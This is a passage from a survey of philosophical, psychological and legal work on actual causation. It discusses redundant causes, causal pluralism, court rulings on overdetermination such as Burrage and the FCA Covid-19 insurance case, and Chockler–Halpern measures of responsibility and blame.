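A client who hired both the assassin and the backup, and wonders whether the assassin was worth the fee, needs to know how much the assassin added to the probability of death. The backup alone would have succeeded four times out of five, so the assassin added 0.2. A definition based on production would attribute the whole death to the assassin.

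This pairing is less secure, because the assassin's poison also displaced the dessert. BV12 accounts for the dessert only if the model has a variable for eating it, so the client has to decide which backups count before using BV12. BV12 also answers its own question incorrectly in the artificial case where the outcome plainly depends on an act with a score of 0.

The question about chance matters to a bodyguard who must decide before dinner whether to try to stop the assassin. Nobody knows yet what the murderer will do, so stopping the assassin has a 10% chance of saving the victim. If the bodyguard went by production, success would look certain. The effort would have been wasted according to dependence, but that verdict uses information the bodyguard did not have.

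The murderer's positive score under Hall07 also makes sense as an answer to this question, although it is wrong as an account of what killed the victim. Before dinner, poisoning the dessert made the death more likely, because the assassin and the backup might both have failed to act. The Hall07 score equals how much the poisoning raised the probability of death.

However, Hall07 does not answer this question consistently. If we add the variable for eating the dessert, the murderer's Hall07 score drops to 0, although the chances before dinner have not changed. We can also work out those chances without a definition of actual causation, by comparing the probability of death with and without the act.

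*Counterfactual spaces* (Park, Yang and Icard, 2026) gives a general way to describe the difference between hindsight and chance. In an ordinary structural causal model, the actual and imagined worlds share all their background conditions, but here the modeller chooses how much they share, from everything to nothing. If the worlds share the murderer's decision, we are asking in hindsight whether stopping the assassin would have saved the victim, and if the decision is independent in each world, we are asking about chance. The worlds can also partly share the decision, for example if the murderer had made a firm plan but might have lost his nerve. The framework shows that both questions are well defined, though it is not a theory of actual causation.

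### Arguments for several concepts

Baxter (2023), in *Kolja Ehrenstein's Causal Pluralism in the Life Sciences*, notes that authors often mean different things by "pluralism". Hall argues that the world contains two causal relations, production and dependence, because no single relation can satisfy all five of his theses. Others argue that people need several concepts of causation for practical purposes.

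Fischer (2021), in *Three Concepts of Actual Causation*, makes the practical argument in detail. Suppose you want to save someone from a trainee assassin. What you have to do depends on the situation:

- If the trainee is working alone, stopping the trainee is enough. Fischer calls the trainee's shot a total cause, which is the same as a cause under the but-for test.
- If a supervisor is ready to step in, the trainee's shot is a path-changing cause. The death depends on it only if we hold fixed that the supervisor does not shoot. You have to stop the trainee and then deal with the supervisor, who becomes a threat because you stopped the trainee.
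- If both shoot at once, each shot is a contributing cause, and you have to stop two independent attacks.

Every total cause is also path-changing, and every path-changing cause is also contributing. The definitions are not new. The path-changing test resembles the 2015 Halpern–Pearl definition applied to single events, and the contributing test resembles the earlier versions. The new claim is that all three are legitimate concepts of actual causation and that asking which one is right is a mistake.

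Mistaking a path-changing cause for one that changes whether the outcome occurs can lead to harmful interventions. In one of Fischer's examples, a fuse blows whenever you start the toaster, and you blame the fuse for your lack of toast. The fuse is only a path-changing cause, so disabling it still leaves you without toast and also causes a short circuit and a fire.

The distinction also helps when two causes seem unequal. A gang leader and his henchman shoot an enemy at the same moment, and either bullet would have killed him. The henchman shoots only if the leader does. Both shots seem to be causes of the death, but stopping the leader would have saved the enemy and stopping the henchman would not. A yes-or-no definition must either treat the two shots alike or exclude the henchman's. For Fischer, the leader's shot is a total cause and the henchman's is merely a contributing one.

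Fischer's concepts do not correspond to Hall's. Suppose a chief lifeguard and an assistant can save a drowning child only by going out together, and the assistant always follows the chief's lead. The chief stays on land because of a storm, so the assistant does too. The drowning depends on the chief's omission but not on the assistant's, and omissions cannot produce anything. The assistant's omission is therefore not a cause in either of Hall's senses, dependence or production, which Fischer finds unintuitive. On Fischer's account, it is a contributing cause.

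Fischer's practical argument works less well for late preemption. To save the bottle, you have to stop both Suzy and Billy, regardless of whose rock would have arrived first. Fischer's tests make Suzy's throw a path-changing cause and leave out Billy's. But Billy's rock is already in the air, so he is a threat whether or not you stop Suzy. A list containing both throws would be more useful to someone trying to protect the bottle. Any good reason to count only Suzy's throw would have to come from some purpose other than prevention.

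Fischer builds on Woodward's *A Functional Account of Causation* (2014), which proposes that we understand causal thinking in terms of its goals, rather than through metaphysics or by reconstructing intuitions. To refute a definition by this standard, we have to show that someone relying on it would go wrong, not just that it gives an odd verdict. The standard does not guarantee pluralism, because it could count against a definition such as BV12 if that definition's scores turn out to depend too much on how the model treats late events to help anyone.

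Kistler (2025) reviews the main theories in *Metaphysics of Causation* and concludes that none gives a complete analysis of causation in other terms. However, he finds that some distinguish several useful concepts, and that some can complement each other.

### Hitchcock's three concepts

In *Three Concepts of Causation*, Hitchcock (2007) suggests that we can do without the concept most of these definitions are meant to capture. In Hitchcock's example, an assassin poisons a king's coffee, and a backup would have poisoned it if the assassin had not. With A for the assassin's act, B for the backup's and D for the death, the equations are A = 1, B = ¬A and D = A ∨ B. We can use them to work out what would have happened under any intervention, but we cannot read off from them that the assassin's act caused the death.

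Hitchcock calls what the equations describe the scientific concept of causation. It is objective, but it does not take the form "C caused E". The "folk attributive" concept, which ordinary people use to assign praise and blame, does take that form. It allows degrees and depends partly on norms. Philosophers have been looking for a third, "metaphysical" concept that would relate one event to another, as the folk concept does, and be as objective as the scientific one. Hitchcock considers this an "unstable compromise" and suggests that the search for it rests on a mistake. The attempts to capture it that Hitchcock lists include Hitchcock's own 2001 definition and Halpern and Pearl's.

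On this view, the equations are enough for predictions and interventions, and the folk concept is enough for blame. This fits two of the questions about the dinner well, because we don't have to decide what "cause" means to calculate what would have happened without the assassin or what the chances were beforehand.

It fits the coroner's question less well, because finding that the poison was in the meal and not the dessert does not seem to involve norms or blame. Hitchcock could reply that a more detailed model can include this finding as the value of a variable, as SH and BH do for whose rock hit the bottle. There would then be no further objective fact about whether the assassin's act "caused" the death.

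### Arguments for a single concept

In the draft paper *Productive Causation*, Abrams argues that only production is causation. Suppose Suzy leaves the office and turns off the lights, not realizing that Billy is still there. Charlie comes in and stabs Billy, who would have seen him coming if the lights had been on. The stabbing depended on what Suzy did, but Abrams holds that only Charlie caused it, while Suzy's act helps to explain how the attack succeeded. Abrams treats omissions in the same way. A gardener who fails to water some plants may be responsible for their death because of a duty to water them, but did not cause it.

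Hall, who had anticipated this objection, grants that production seems the more central notion but keeps dependence as a kind of causation because of its role in explanation and decisions. Jonathan Schaffer similarly writes that dependence "paddles, waddles, and quacks like causation". Abrams replies that all explanations involve some kind of dependence, including logical and moral ones, so the importance of dependence to explanation does not make it causation. According to Abrams, a dependence is causal when it holds because of some productive process. For example, the plants' death depended on the gardener only because a biochemical process was killing them.

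Strevens (2013), in *Causality Reunified*, argues that a fact about what made a difference summarizes an underlying network of causal influence, just as a fact about an object's centre of mass summarizes how its mass is distributed.

Much of this is compatible with giving different answers to different questions. Abrams accepts that people making decisions need to know about dependence, but objects to calling it causation. The security reviewer would get the same advice either way. The claim that dependence always rests on production is more substantial, but even if it is true, we can't use one in place of the other. Antipluralists also disagree about which concept to keep. In *One Concept of Causation with Paul Henne*, Henne argues that recent experiments point to a single concept, but a counterfactual one.

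Another view is that there is one broad concept of causation, and that our interests determine which causes we mention. Hitchcock describes this as the predominant view and attributes it to Lewis and Hall, among others. For example, Hall is willing to count the Big Bang among the causes of today's snowfall, although nobody asked about the snow would mention it. On this view, it is a mistake to treat an unhelpful answer as false.

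This explains why we mention a lightning strike and not the oxygen in the air. But it can only explain why we leave out genuine causes, so the broad concept has to include everything that anyone could properly call a cause, including both Suzy's throw at the bottle and Billy's shot at the enemy pilot. The NESS test is broad enough for both, but it also makes the boulder a cause of the hiker's survival. Most people deny that the boulder was a cause, rather than just leaving it out of their explanations. Fischer considers a similar proposal, to treat the contributing concept as the only one, and replies that this would lose the difference between the gang leader and the henchman.

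McDonnell thinks philosophers trying to define causation have confused two things, making a contribution and making a particular difference that interests us. Each member of a firing squad contributes to the prisoner's death, but none of them makes the difference between life and death. McDonnell does not say which of the two a definition should capture. If philosophers have been switching between the two, some of their counterexamples may not refute the definitions they were meant to challenge.

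Most authors have still kept looking for one definition, including Beckers and Vennekens in 2018 and Beckers in 2021. Andreas and Günther argue that their analysis fits our causal judgments better than counterfactual accounts do. This need not conflict with pluralism, since a definition could be the best answer to one question among several. But comparing definitions by their verdicts on a standard list of cases makes sense only if the verdicts all answer the same question.

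### Whether the disagreements survive

If the definitions disagree only because they answer different questions, the conflict should disappear once everyone uses the same question, outcome and model. This seems to happen with the two fires. Each fire helped to destroy the house, and putting out either one alone would not have saved it. People who accept both statements can still argue about whether to call each fire a cause, but it is hard to see what else they disagree about.

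Switches are more difficult. Suppose both bulbs in the lamp are certain to work. Everyone can agree on the wiring, that the room would have been bright without Filipa's flip, and that the flip did not raise the chance of light, but still disagree about whether the flip was a cause of the brightness. Under Hall's account of production, it was. Lee and Bareinboim exclude it, although they also require a cause to be productive. Andreas and Günther added a condition to one of their definitions specifically to deal with certain switches.

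Most people call the thrower's grievance a cause of the broken window but deny that the flip was a cause of the room being lit. A pluralist could still separate two questions: whether an event was part of the process that led to the outcome, and whether it made a difference to whether the outcome occurred. But the answers are yes and no in both cases, so separating the questions doesn't explain why people judge the cases differently.

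None of the four questions clearly explains this pair of verdicts. Production counts both the grievance and the flip as causes. Dependence counts neither, nor does BV12 if the backups are certain to work. Hall07 gives the usual verdict on each, but only if the model includes a variable for the other person's grievance and none for the presence of the left bulb. If we ask about chance in both cases, we should allow for the possibility that nobody had screwed in the left bulb, and the flip then counts as a cause too. People who accept both usual verdicts must therefore be answering some other question or judging the two cases by different standards.

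Asking what brought the outcome about is nearly the same as asking what caused it, so the question does not settle the matter. Hall's account of production, the NESS test and CNESS can all be read as answers to it, and read that way they are rivals, because they give different results in some cases.

Woodward's standard does not support the usual verdicts here, at least when the purpose is prevention. Someone who wants the room dark and is told that the flip caused the brightness may flip the switch back and find the other bulb lit. Someone who wants to protect the window may settle the thrower's grievance and find that the other person throws a rock instead. The flip and the grievance are both path-changing causes in Fischer's sense, and in both cases prevention requires dealing with the backup as well. Any practical reason to call only the grievance a cause must come from another purpose,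 such as deciding whom to blame.

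## How people and courts judge redundant causes

The arguments for and against each definition rest largely on what most people would say about Suzy's throw, Filipa's flip or the two fires. Psychologists have tested such judgments in experiments, and courts have decided real cases. Both kinds of evidence need some care, because participants and courts were often asked who was responsible or who should pay, rather than what caused the outcome.

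### Responsibility in team games

*Causal Responsibility and Counterfactuals* (Lagnado, Gerstenberg and Zultan, 2013) begins with a real case of symmetric overdetermination. Three police marksmen shot a barrister who had aimed a gun at police during a siege at his London house. The bullets hit his brain, heart and liver, and the post-mortem found that each wound alone could have killed him. His death did not depend on any one shot, yet the official causes of death were the three wounds. The inquest ruled that the shots were lawful, so the marksmen caused the death but were not legally to blame for it.

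Experiments on such cases often use games because the rules make clear whose success or failure was enough to decide the result. In Gerstenberg and Lagnado's 2010 triangle game, each participant joined three imaginary teammates in estimating the number of triangles in a complicated figure. Under one rule, the team won if at least one player was exactly right. If two players were right, the win had the same structure as the two fires. Participants then rated each player's responsibility from 0 to 10. A successful player received less credit when more teammates had also succeeded. Under another rule, the team won only if every player came within two of the correct answer. When the team lost, a player who had failed received less blame if more teammates had also failed.

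A 2012 experiment by Zultan, Gerstenberg and Lagnado suggests that people don't simply divide a fixed amount of credit or blame among everyone involved. In the experiment, a team needed C and D to succeed, along with at least one of A and B. The researchers compared two losses in which A and two other players failed. Only C succeeded in the first loss, and only B in the second. Equal sharing predicts the same blame for A in both, but participants blamed A less when B succeeded, since B had already done the job that A failed to do.

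In the 2013 experiment, 40 people recruited online rated how responsible player A was for a team's result, on a scale from 0 to 100. In one set of games, the team could never win unless A succeeded, which kept A's importance constant. When two other players' results would have had to change before the outcome depended on A, the average rating was 48. When only one would have had to change, it was 58. In two games where the outcome already depended on A, the averages were 82 and 90.

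Under the but-for test, no one would be responsible in the first two games. The ratings therefore fit better with definitions that count each redundant act as a cause, such as the NESS test and the earlier Halpern–Pearl versions. They don't help us choose among these definitions, and they also fit the 2015 version if people hold someone responsible for being part of a cause.

Participants also considered how important a player seemed before the game began. In two of the losses, two changes were needed before the outcome depended on A. A's average responsibility rating was 54 when the team could not have won without A, and 31 when a teammate could have taken A's place. The effect was strong enough to reverse the expected order. When everyone failed, participants held A more responsible if the team had needed all its players to succeed than if it had needed only one, even though A alone could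 have saved the team only when one success was enough.

Lagnado and colleagues combined this measure of importance with the number of changes needed, and the combination had a correlation of 0.90 with the ratings. The number of changes alone had a correlation of 0.77. However, combining importance with a plain but-for test gave 0.89, so the overall fit provides little reason to prefer counting changes to the but-for test. The main evidence for counting changes comes from games where A's importance stayed the same, and the difference between one change and two was small in those games.

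None of these participants had to say what caused the result. In the triangle game, a player who missed by four received more blame than one who missed by three, even though both failed and the extra error made no difference to the team. Participants seem to have been judging performance as well as causal contribution. Their ratings are better evidence about responsibility than about which acts are causes.

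### Whether it happened and how it happened

Blame is less of a problem in experiments on physical events such as collisions. *A counterfactual simulation model of causal judgments for physical events* (Gerstenberg, Goodman and colleagues, 2021) compared pairs of situations in which the same things happened but different things would have happened without the candidate cause. Participants' causal judgments differed greatly within these pairs. This is difficult to explain if people judge causes only by the process that took place, as Hall's account of production would suggest.

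One proposal is that people mentally simulate what would have happened without the candidate cause. A model based on this idea fitted people's judgments better than one based on features of the actual events. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Causal Reasoning* also cites eye-tracking evidence that people simulate alternatives when they judge collisions.

The model in MIT CSAIL's *A Counterfactual Simulation Model of Causal Judgment* goes beyond the but-for test by testing whether the candidate cause affected how the outcome occurred, as well as whether it occurred. Suzy's throw made no difference to whether the bottle shattered, but it made a large difference to how. Billy's throw made almost no difference to either. Testing for effects on how the outcome occurred resembles Lewis's theory of influence, and it captures some of what Hall attributed to production while still using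 counterfactuals.

Like influence, the model does not easily separate Suzy's throw from Filipa's flip, which also changed only how the outcome occurred. The model is meant to predict ratings, and a rating can be low without being zero. Getting a yes-or-no verdict from it would require choosing a threshold.

### Norms and redundant acts

The best-known experiment on norms involves two acts that were both needed for the outcome. In a story by Joshua Knobe and Ben Fraser, a receptionist keeps pens on her desk. Administrative assistants may take them, but professors are not supposed to. An assistant and Professor Smith each take a pen. Later, the receptionist needs to write down an important message and has no pens left.

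The problem depended on both acts, so both are causes under the but-for test and all three Halpern–Pearl versions. But participants were much more willing to say that the professor caused the problem. *Graded Causation and Defaults* reports that when other researchers repeated the experiment with a seven-point scale, average agreement was 4.05 for the professor and 2.51 for the assistant. The paper explains the difference with its ranking of situations by normality. It is more normal for the professor to leave the pens alone than for the assistant to, which makes the professor's act the better cause.

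*A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025) cites a growing number of studies, including Icard, Kominsky and Knobe (2017), in which people prefer the abnormal act as the cause if the outcome needed both acts, but the normal act if either would have been enough. One proposed explanation is that people imagine many ways things could have gone and favour the act that would have made a difference more often.

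As a simplified example of how this could work, suppose the northern fire burns on nine days out of ten and the southern fire on one day out of ten, independently of each other.

- If both fires are needed to destroy the house, each makes a difference only when the other burns. That is 10% of days for the northern fire and 90% for the southern.
- If either fire is enough, each makes a difference only when the other does not burn. That is 90% of days for the northern fire and 10% for the southern.

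The unusual southern fire ranks higher in the first case, and the ordinary northern fire ranks higher in the second. Hall07, the probabilistic version of Hall's 2007 definition, also ranks the northern fire higher when either fire is enough, with scores of 0.9 for the northern fire and 0.1 for the southern.

The normality ranking does not produce this reversal, because both fires have the same witness, in which neither burns. The adjustment for norms in *Combining Probabilistic, Causal, and Normative Reasoning in CP-logic*, designed for cases like the pens, removes the effect found when either act is enough. It multiplies each Hall07 score by the probability that the fire would not normally have burned, which gives 0.9 × 0.1 for the northern fire and 0.1 × 0.9 for the southern, so the two fires tie.

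Blame does not easily explain the reversal, even if people who say that the professor "caused the problem" mean that the professor is to blame. A person who breaks a rule should not become less blameworthy than someone who follows it merely because either act was enough. The preference also appears when an event is only statistically unusual and nobody has broken a rule.

Participants may instead be choosing which cause to mention. According to *A Communication-First Account of Explanation*, speakers choose the cause that would be most useful to a listener who wants to control the outcome. A participant could prefer to mention the northern fire and still believe that the southern fire was a cause. If participants are choosing in this way, these experiments show how people select among causes, and someone defining "cause" in Hall's egalitarian sense does not need to reproduce the results.

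Halpern and Hitchcock think norms are part of the concept of actual causation. In *Compact Representations of Extended Causal Models* (2013), they describe it as "partly objective and partly value-laden". They reject a proposal by Franz Huber to represent causal structure and normality with a single ordering, because only normality depends on social rules and moral norms. The experiments fit their view, but they also fit the view that norms only affect which causes people mention.

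### Do people use two concepts?

Hall's distinction between production and dependence leads to the testable prediction that people should sometimes look for a physical connection and sometimes for a difference to the outcome. In *Causal–explanatory pluralism*, Lombrozo (2010) used cases of double prevention and late preemption, in which a cause either is physically connected to the outcome or makes a difference to it, but not both. Participants based their judgments mainly on dependence when they understood an event in terms of a goal or function, and on both dependence and physical connection when they understood it as a mechanism.

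The results suggest that people would be more willing to call Billy a cause of Suzy's bombing if he shot down the enemy pilot to protect her than if his gun went off by accident. In both cases, the bombing depends on Billy's shot but has no physical connection to it. The results support Hall's claim that both relations matter, but not a simple division in which people use one or the other.

Later evidence is less favourable to the two-concept account. *Revisiting Causal Pluralism* describes two preregistered experiments on double prevention, with 400 and 450 participants, whose results contradicted its predictions. Dinh and Danks (2020), in *Causal Pluralism in Philosophy*, argue that the appearance of two concepts comes from differences in method. Some psychologists study how people perceive causes and others how people infer them, and each method tends to support a different theory. For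 example, a researcher who shows people colliding objects may find that physical contact matters because the display makes contact visible.

Even if people have two concepts, psychologists still have to explain how they are related and when people use each one, as The Brains Blog's *Cognitive Science of Philosophy Symposium* points out. Without that explanation, almost any pattern of answers could count as support for pluralism.

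### Two fires in court

Real cases resemble the philosophers' example of the two fires, although the facts are less tidy. In *Anderson v. Minneapolis, St. Paul & Sault Ste. Marie Railway Co.*, a landowner claimed that a locomotive had started a bog fire that later flared up and burned his property. The railway replied that other fires had been sweeping towards the property that day. According to LexPlug's summary, the court ruled that someone who wrongfully starts a fire is liable if the fire was a "material and substantial factor" in the loss, even if it merged with another fire that would have been enough to cause the loss.

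It isn't clear that the loss was overdetermined. According to Casebriefs' summary, the landowner said the bog fire burned his property shortly before one of the great fires arrived. If so, this would be late preemption, with the great fire in Billy's position. According to the Minnesota Supreme Court's opinion (1920), the landowner also produced evidence that the railway's own locomotive had started the other fires too. In that case, the loss may have depended on the railway's conduct as a whole, just as it would depend on a single spark that started both fires.

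The rule makes the railway liable on all these accounts, which helps a court that can't establish exactly what happened. But it gives no test for whether a factor is substantial. The NESS test is better here because it counts the bog fire as a cause whether the fires merged or the bog fire arrived first.

In *Kingston v. Chicago & N.W. Ry. Co.*, a 1927 Wisconsin case, the court relied on an earlier rule that when two causes are each enough for an injury and "each attributable to the negligence of a responsible person", each wrongdoer is liable for the whole loss. The reasons given are that each wrongdoer in effect adopts the other's conduct, and that nobody can divide the damage between them.

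These are reasons for making people pay, but they don't show that each fire was a cause. The formal definitions also have no restriction to responsible people. Whether the northern fire helped to burn down a house doesn't depend on whether a person or lightning started the southern one. The Minnesota rule applies to natural fires too, so it is closer to the NESS test.

The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of the law, has a more exact rule. If several acts occur, and each alone would have been a but-for cause of the harm at the same time had the others been absent, then each counts as a factual cause. Hall's 2007 definition and the earlier Halpern–Pearl versions treat the fires in the same way. In cases of preemption, the words "at the same time" prevent a court from counting Billy's throw as a cause by imagining that Suzy had not thrown.

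### A contributing drug

The U.S. Supreme Court took a stricter approach in *Burrage v. United States* (2014). Joshua Banka died after a binge on several drugs, including heroin he had bought from Marcus Burrage. Federal law sets a minimum sentence of 20 years if a death "results from" a drug the defendant supplied. Two experts testified that the heroin had contributed to the death, but neither could say whether Banka would have lived without it. The trial judge told the jury that a contributing cause was enough.

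The Supreme Court reversed the conviction on that count. It held that, at least where the drug would not have been enough to kill by itself, the prosecution must prove that the victim would have lived without it. This is the but-for test, and the Court defended it as the ordinary meaning of the phrase. If a baseball team wins 1–0 on a home run, the victory resulted from the home run, but the Court thought a reader would be surprised to learn that a 5–2 victory resulted from a home run in the first inning.

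The NESS test gives a different result for the second game. The team needed only three runs to win, and the home run together with two others would have been enough, so the home run passes the test. The home run is also part of a cause under the 2015 Halpern–Pearl version, because taking away three runs would have removed the team's lead. Both results sound better if we say the home run contributed to the victory. The Court accepted that Congress could have written "contributes to" in the law, but Congress had not done so.

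The government proposed that a drug should count as a cause if it was part of a combination on which the death depended. The Court objected that jurors would have to guess how large the contribution had to be, for example whether it was enough that a drug made the death 50%, 15% or 5% more likely. The Court also relied on the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve doubts about a criminal law in the defendant's favour. That rule is a reason for caution about punishment and would not apply to someone who only wanted to know what killed Banka.

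*Burrage* does not settle cases like the two fires. The U.S. Supreme Court discussed a victim whom one attacker stabs while another, acting independently, shoots him in the head. Each wound is fatal, and courts generally hold the first attacker liable. The Court neither accepted nor rejected this rule, because no expert had said that the heroin alone would have killed Banka. Justice Ginsburg, joined by Justice Sotomayor, agreed with the result but denied that a word must have the same scope in every legal rule. On that view, the decision interprets one sentencing law and has little bearing on causation elsewhere.

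### One case of Covid-19 among many

The UK Supreme Court considered redundant causes on a much larger scale in *Financial Conduct Authority v Arch Insurance UK Ltd* (2021). Some businesses had insurance against losses resulting from a notifiable disease within 25 miles of their premises. The government's Covid-19 restrictions then forced many to close. The insurers argued that, because the outbreak was national, the restrictions would have been the same without the cases within 25 miles of any one business.

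The judges accepted that this was probably true. They also agreed that, in the vast majority of cases, an event does not cause something that would have happened without it. But they held that there are exceptions, starting with the two fires in *Anderson* and *Kingston*. They then considered an example adapted from the legal scholar Jane Stapleton, in which 20 people push a bus over a cliff when 13 or 14 would have been enough. No one person's push was necessary or sufficient, yet it would be absurd to conclude that nobody's push caused the loss of the bus.

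The court applied the same reasoning to the disease, holding that each case of Covid-19 that had occurred by the date of a government measure was an equally effective cause of that measure. A business therefore needed to show only that there had been at least one case inside the circle, according to the UK Supreme Court's press summary (2021). The insurers had also proposed weighing the cases inside the circle against the far more numerous ones outside, but the court rejected this as unworkable and unreasonable.

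This result matches the NESS test, since each person belongs to some group that was just large enough to move the bus. Under the Halpern–Pearl versions, the 20 people are causes or parts of causes, like the eleven voters. These definitions are all harder to apply to the pandemic, because we have to suppose that some number of cases, however vague, would have been enough to make the government act.

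The judges did not adopt the theory behind the NESS test, however. They quoted Richard Wright, who argues that even a teaspoon of water contributes to a flood. If a million people each poured in a teaspoonful and none of them contributed, the flood would have no cause. Wright treats this as a matter of fact, to be settled before deciding who should pay. The judges disagreed, holding that whether one of very many events counts as a cause "must always depend on the context in which the question is asked".

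In this case, the context was a contract. The parties knew that an infectious disease was unlikely to stay inside a circle around one business, and the policies did not exclude losses that cases elsewhere had also caused. Under a different contract, the same pandemic and equations could have led to a different ruling.

### Defective products in the European Union

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) updates the rules on compensation for harm from defective products and expressly includes software. It covers products that go on the market or into service after 8 December 2026, and member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law.

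A person who claims compensation must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. Two presumptions make the last step easier:

- A court must presume the link if the product was defective and the damage is of a kind typically consistent with the defect.
- It must also presume the link if the claimant shows that it is likely but faces excessive difficulty in proving it, for example because of technical complexity.

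The defendant can rebut either presumption. If two or more companies are liable for the same damage, the claimant can recover the full amount from any of them, and a company that pays can seek contributions from the others under national law. A company's liability stays the same if someone else's act helped cause the damage, but a court may reduce it if the injured person was at fault.

These rules help when the evidence is incomplete, but they don't settle what a causal link is, and the directive's list of definitions doesn't include the term. Suppose two heating controllers from different companies have defective software, each starts a fire, and either fire would have destroyed the house. The first presumption should apply to both companies, but each could try to rebut it by proving that the other's fire would have destroyed the house anyway. If a causal link requires dependence, both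 would succeed and the owner would get nothing. Under the NESS test, both would fail and each could have to pay the full amount. The rule for several liable companies doesn't decide between these results, because it applies only to companies that are already liable.

### What this evidence can settle

A definition meant to describe ordinary judgments has to fit experimental results. The but-for test does not fully describe these judgments, since people give credit and blame to players whose success or failure made no difference to the outcome. A purely physical account of production also fails, because people's judgments change with what would have happened otherwise. Neither result is evidence against a definition made for another purpose, such as working out which single change would have saved a house.

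Clark Glymour and colleagues criticize how philosophers use such judgments. They argue that definitions of actual causation rest on intuitions about a very small share of the possible causal structures, and that adding a few variables to a simple model creates problems the definitions cannot handle. Lagnado and colleagues largely agree. They warn that people's judgments may not be stable in more complex cases. They think psychologists should look for general principles that allow for differences between people and contexts, rather than necessary and sufficient conditions.

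Court rulings are even weaker evidence about what causation is, because judges also interpret statutes and contracts and decide who should bear a loss. A court could hold both fire-starters liable while agreeing with Mackie that neither fire, by itself, was the cause. Still, courts have repeatedly refused to let each wrongdoer escape responsibility by pointing to the other, and even *Burrage* did not rule out that refusal. A legal system that used only the but-for test for causation would need some other way to hold them responsible.

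The two-fires case also shows the limits of the but-for test more clearly than it shows which definition should replace it. Several definitions agree about the fires but disagree about switches, and none of these rulings depended on a switch.

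## From being a cause to a degree of responsibility

The earlier versions of the Halpern–Pearl definition count every voter on the winning side as a cause, whether the vote was 6–5 or 11–0. Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, distinguish the two cases by degree of responsibility, a number between 0 and 1.

An act that did not cause the outcome has degree 0. If the act was a cause, its degree is

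1/(k + 1)

where k is the smallest number of changes to other variables after which the outcome depends on the act. Chockler and Halpern use the 2001 Halpern–Pearl definition, so the changes have to belong to a witness which that definition accepts.

In a 6–5 vote, the result depends on each winning vote, so k = 0 and each of the six voters has degree 1. In an 11–0 vote, five other voters have to switch sides before the result depends on any one vote, so k = 5 and each voter has degree 1/6. At 1001–0, the degree falls to 1/501. Each of the two fires has degree 1/2 if either alone was enough to destroy the house, and degree 1 if it took both. In McDonnell's firing squad of eight, seven have to hold their fire before the death depends on the eighth, so each has degree 1/8.

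Keeping a fact as it was does not count as a change, so Suzy's throw has degree of responsibility 1, because the shattering depends on it once we hold fixed that Billy's rock did not hit. But this witness requires Billy's accurate throw to miss even though Suzy does not throw. If we rule that out as unreasonable, we have to suppose that Billy did not throw, which is a change, and Suzy's degree drops to 1/2.

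The degree of responsibility measures how close an act came to deciding the outcome. Engineers can use it to find weak points. If a system works only because of one part, that part has degree 1. If three parts can each do the job alone, each has degree 1/3, and the system survives the loss of any two. Chockler and Halpern remark that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name.

### The size of a contribution

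A measure that counts changes doesn't reflect how much each act contributed. A lone voter who decides an election 1–0 has degree 1, and so does each winning voter at 100–99, even though each of those hundred voted the same way as 99 others. In *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014), Halpern calls the measure "admittedly a naive definition" and considers some alternatives.

Suppose one voter controls eight votes, another controls three, and both back the winner. If the first voter can split the eight votes, a 4–4 split would make the second voter decisive. That is one change, so k = 1 and the second voter's degree of responsibility is 1/(k + 1) = 1/2. The degree would still be 1/2 if the first voter controlled 1,000 votes and the second only one. Replacing 1/(k + 1) with 1/2ᵏ would not help, because both formulas give 1/2 when k = 1, though it would lower each voter's degree to 1/32 in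 an 11–0 vote where everyone has one vote. A more promising idea is to count the ways of making a voter decisive. Three of the eight possible changes to the first voter's block make the second voter decisive, so the second voter's degree would be 3/8.

Another option is to give the variables weights. Chockler and Halpern illustrate this with a porch that can hold only 999 pounds and collapses after one person leaves 900 pounds of garbage on it and another leaves 100. They give both people degree 1/2 and suggest that weights would give the first person a higher degree. But the porch would have held if either load had been missing, so by their own definition each person has degree 1. Weights don't change this, because each person is already decisive without any change to the other's load. Weights do distinguish the two people if the porch can hold only 50 pounds. Each person then becomes decisive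 only when we remove the other's load, and the weighted degrees are 900/1000 and 100/1000.

### What the agent believed

The degree of responsibility depends on what actually happened, which the agent may not have known. Chockler and Halpern therefore define a degree of blame. We list the situations the agent considered possible before acting, find the degree of responsibility the act would have in each, and take the average weighted by probability:

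degree of blame = Σ (degree of responsibility in s) × (probability of s)

where s ranges over the situations. Suppose someone lights the northern fire, knows that one fire is enough, and thinks there is an even chance that the southern fire is burning too. The degree of blame is ½ × ½ + ½ × 1 = 3/4, whatever the southern fire turns out to have done.

An agent's degree of blame can differ greatly from their degree of responsibility. For example, ten marksmen shoot at a prisoner, but only one rifle contains a live bullet, and nobody knows which. The marksman with the live bullet has degree of responsibility 1 and the others have 0, but each of the ten has degree of blame 1/10.

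Degree of blame can be calculated from probabilities other than the agent's own. A doctor who has never heard of a drug's side effects has degree of blame 0 for a patient's death relative to what the doctor believed, but a lawyer can argue that the doctor should have read the literature and checked the patient's blood pressure.

The degree of blame also depends on when we assess the probabilities. If Joe sprays his cornfield with insecticide, his neighbour's chance of catching a cold rises from 20% to 30%. Beforehand, there is a 10% chance that the spraying will cause a cold, so Joe's degree of blame is 0.1. If the neighbour does catch a cold, the chance that the spraying caused it is one in three, so Joe's degree of blame rises to 1/3.

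### The measure for joint causes

Under the 2015 Halpern–Pearl definition, each of the two fires is only part of a joint cause, and a witness contains only actual facts. Alechina, Halpern and Logan (2017), in *Causality, Responsibility and Blame in Team Plans*, use a formula that fits this definition:

1/(size of the joint cause + size of the witness)

If an act belongs to several joint causes, or a cause has several witnesses, we take the highest degree of responsibility. An act that is not part of any cause has degree 0.

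The two fires form a joint cause of size 2 with an empty witness, so each has degree 1/2. In the 11–0 vote, a joint cause contains six votes, so each has degree 1/6. In the 6–5 vote, a single vote is a cause by itself, so it has degree 1. The two measures agree here because the other members of the joint cause are the same acts we had to change under the earlier measure.

The older and newer measures disagree when the witness holds facts fixed, because the newer measure counts those facts. Suzy's throw is a cause of size 1, and its witness has size 1 because it holds fixed that Billy's rock did not hit, so the newer measure gives the throw degree 1/2. Suppose a trainee assassin has three supervisors, each ready to shoot if everyone before them fails. To make the death depend on the trainee's shot, we have to hold fixed that none of the three shot. The trainee's degree is 1 under the older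 measure and 1/4 under the newer one. It is hard to see why the trainee should be less responsible because there were more supervisors who did nothing.

The measures also give different results for Dyrkolbotn's example, in which Jane gives Bob half a lethal dose of poison and Julie gives him a full lethal dose. Jane's degree of responsibility is 1/2 under the older measure, because the death would depend on her dose if Julie had given only half a lethal dose. It is 0 under the newer measure.

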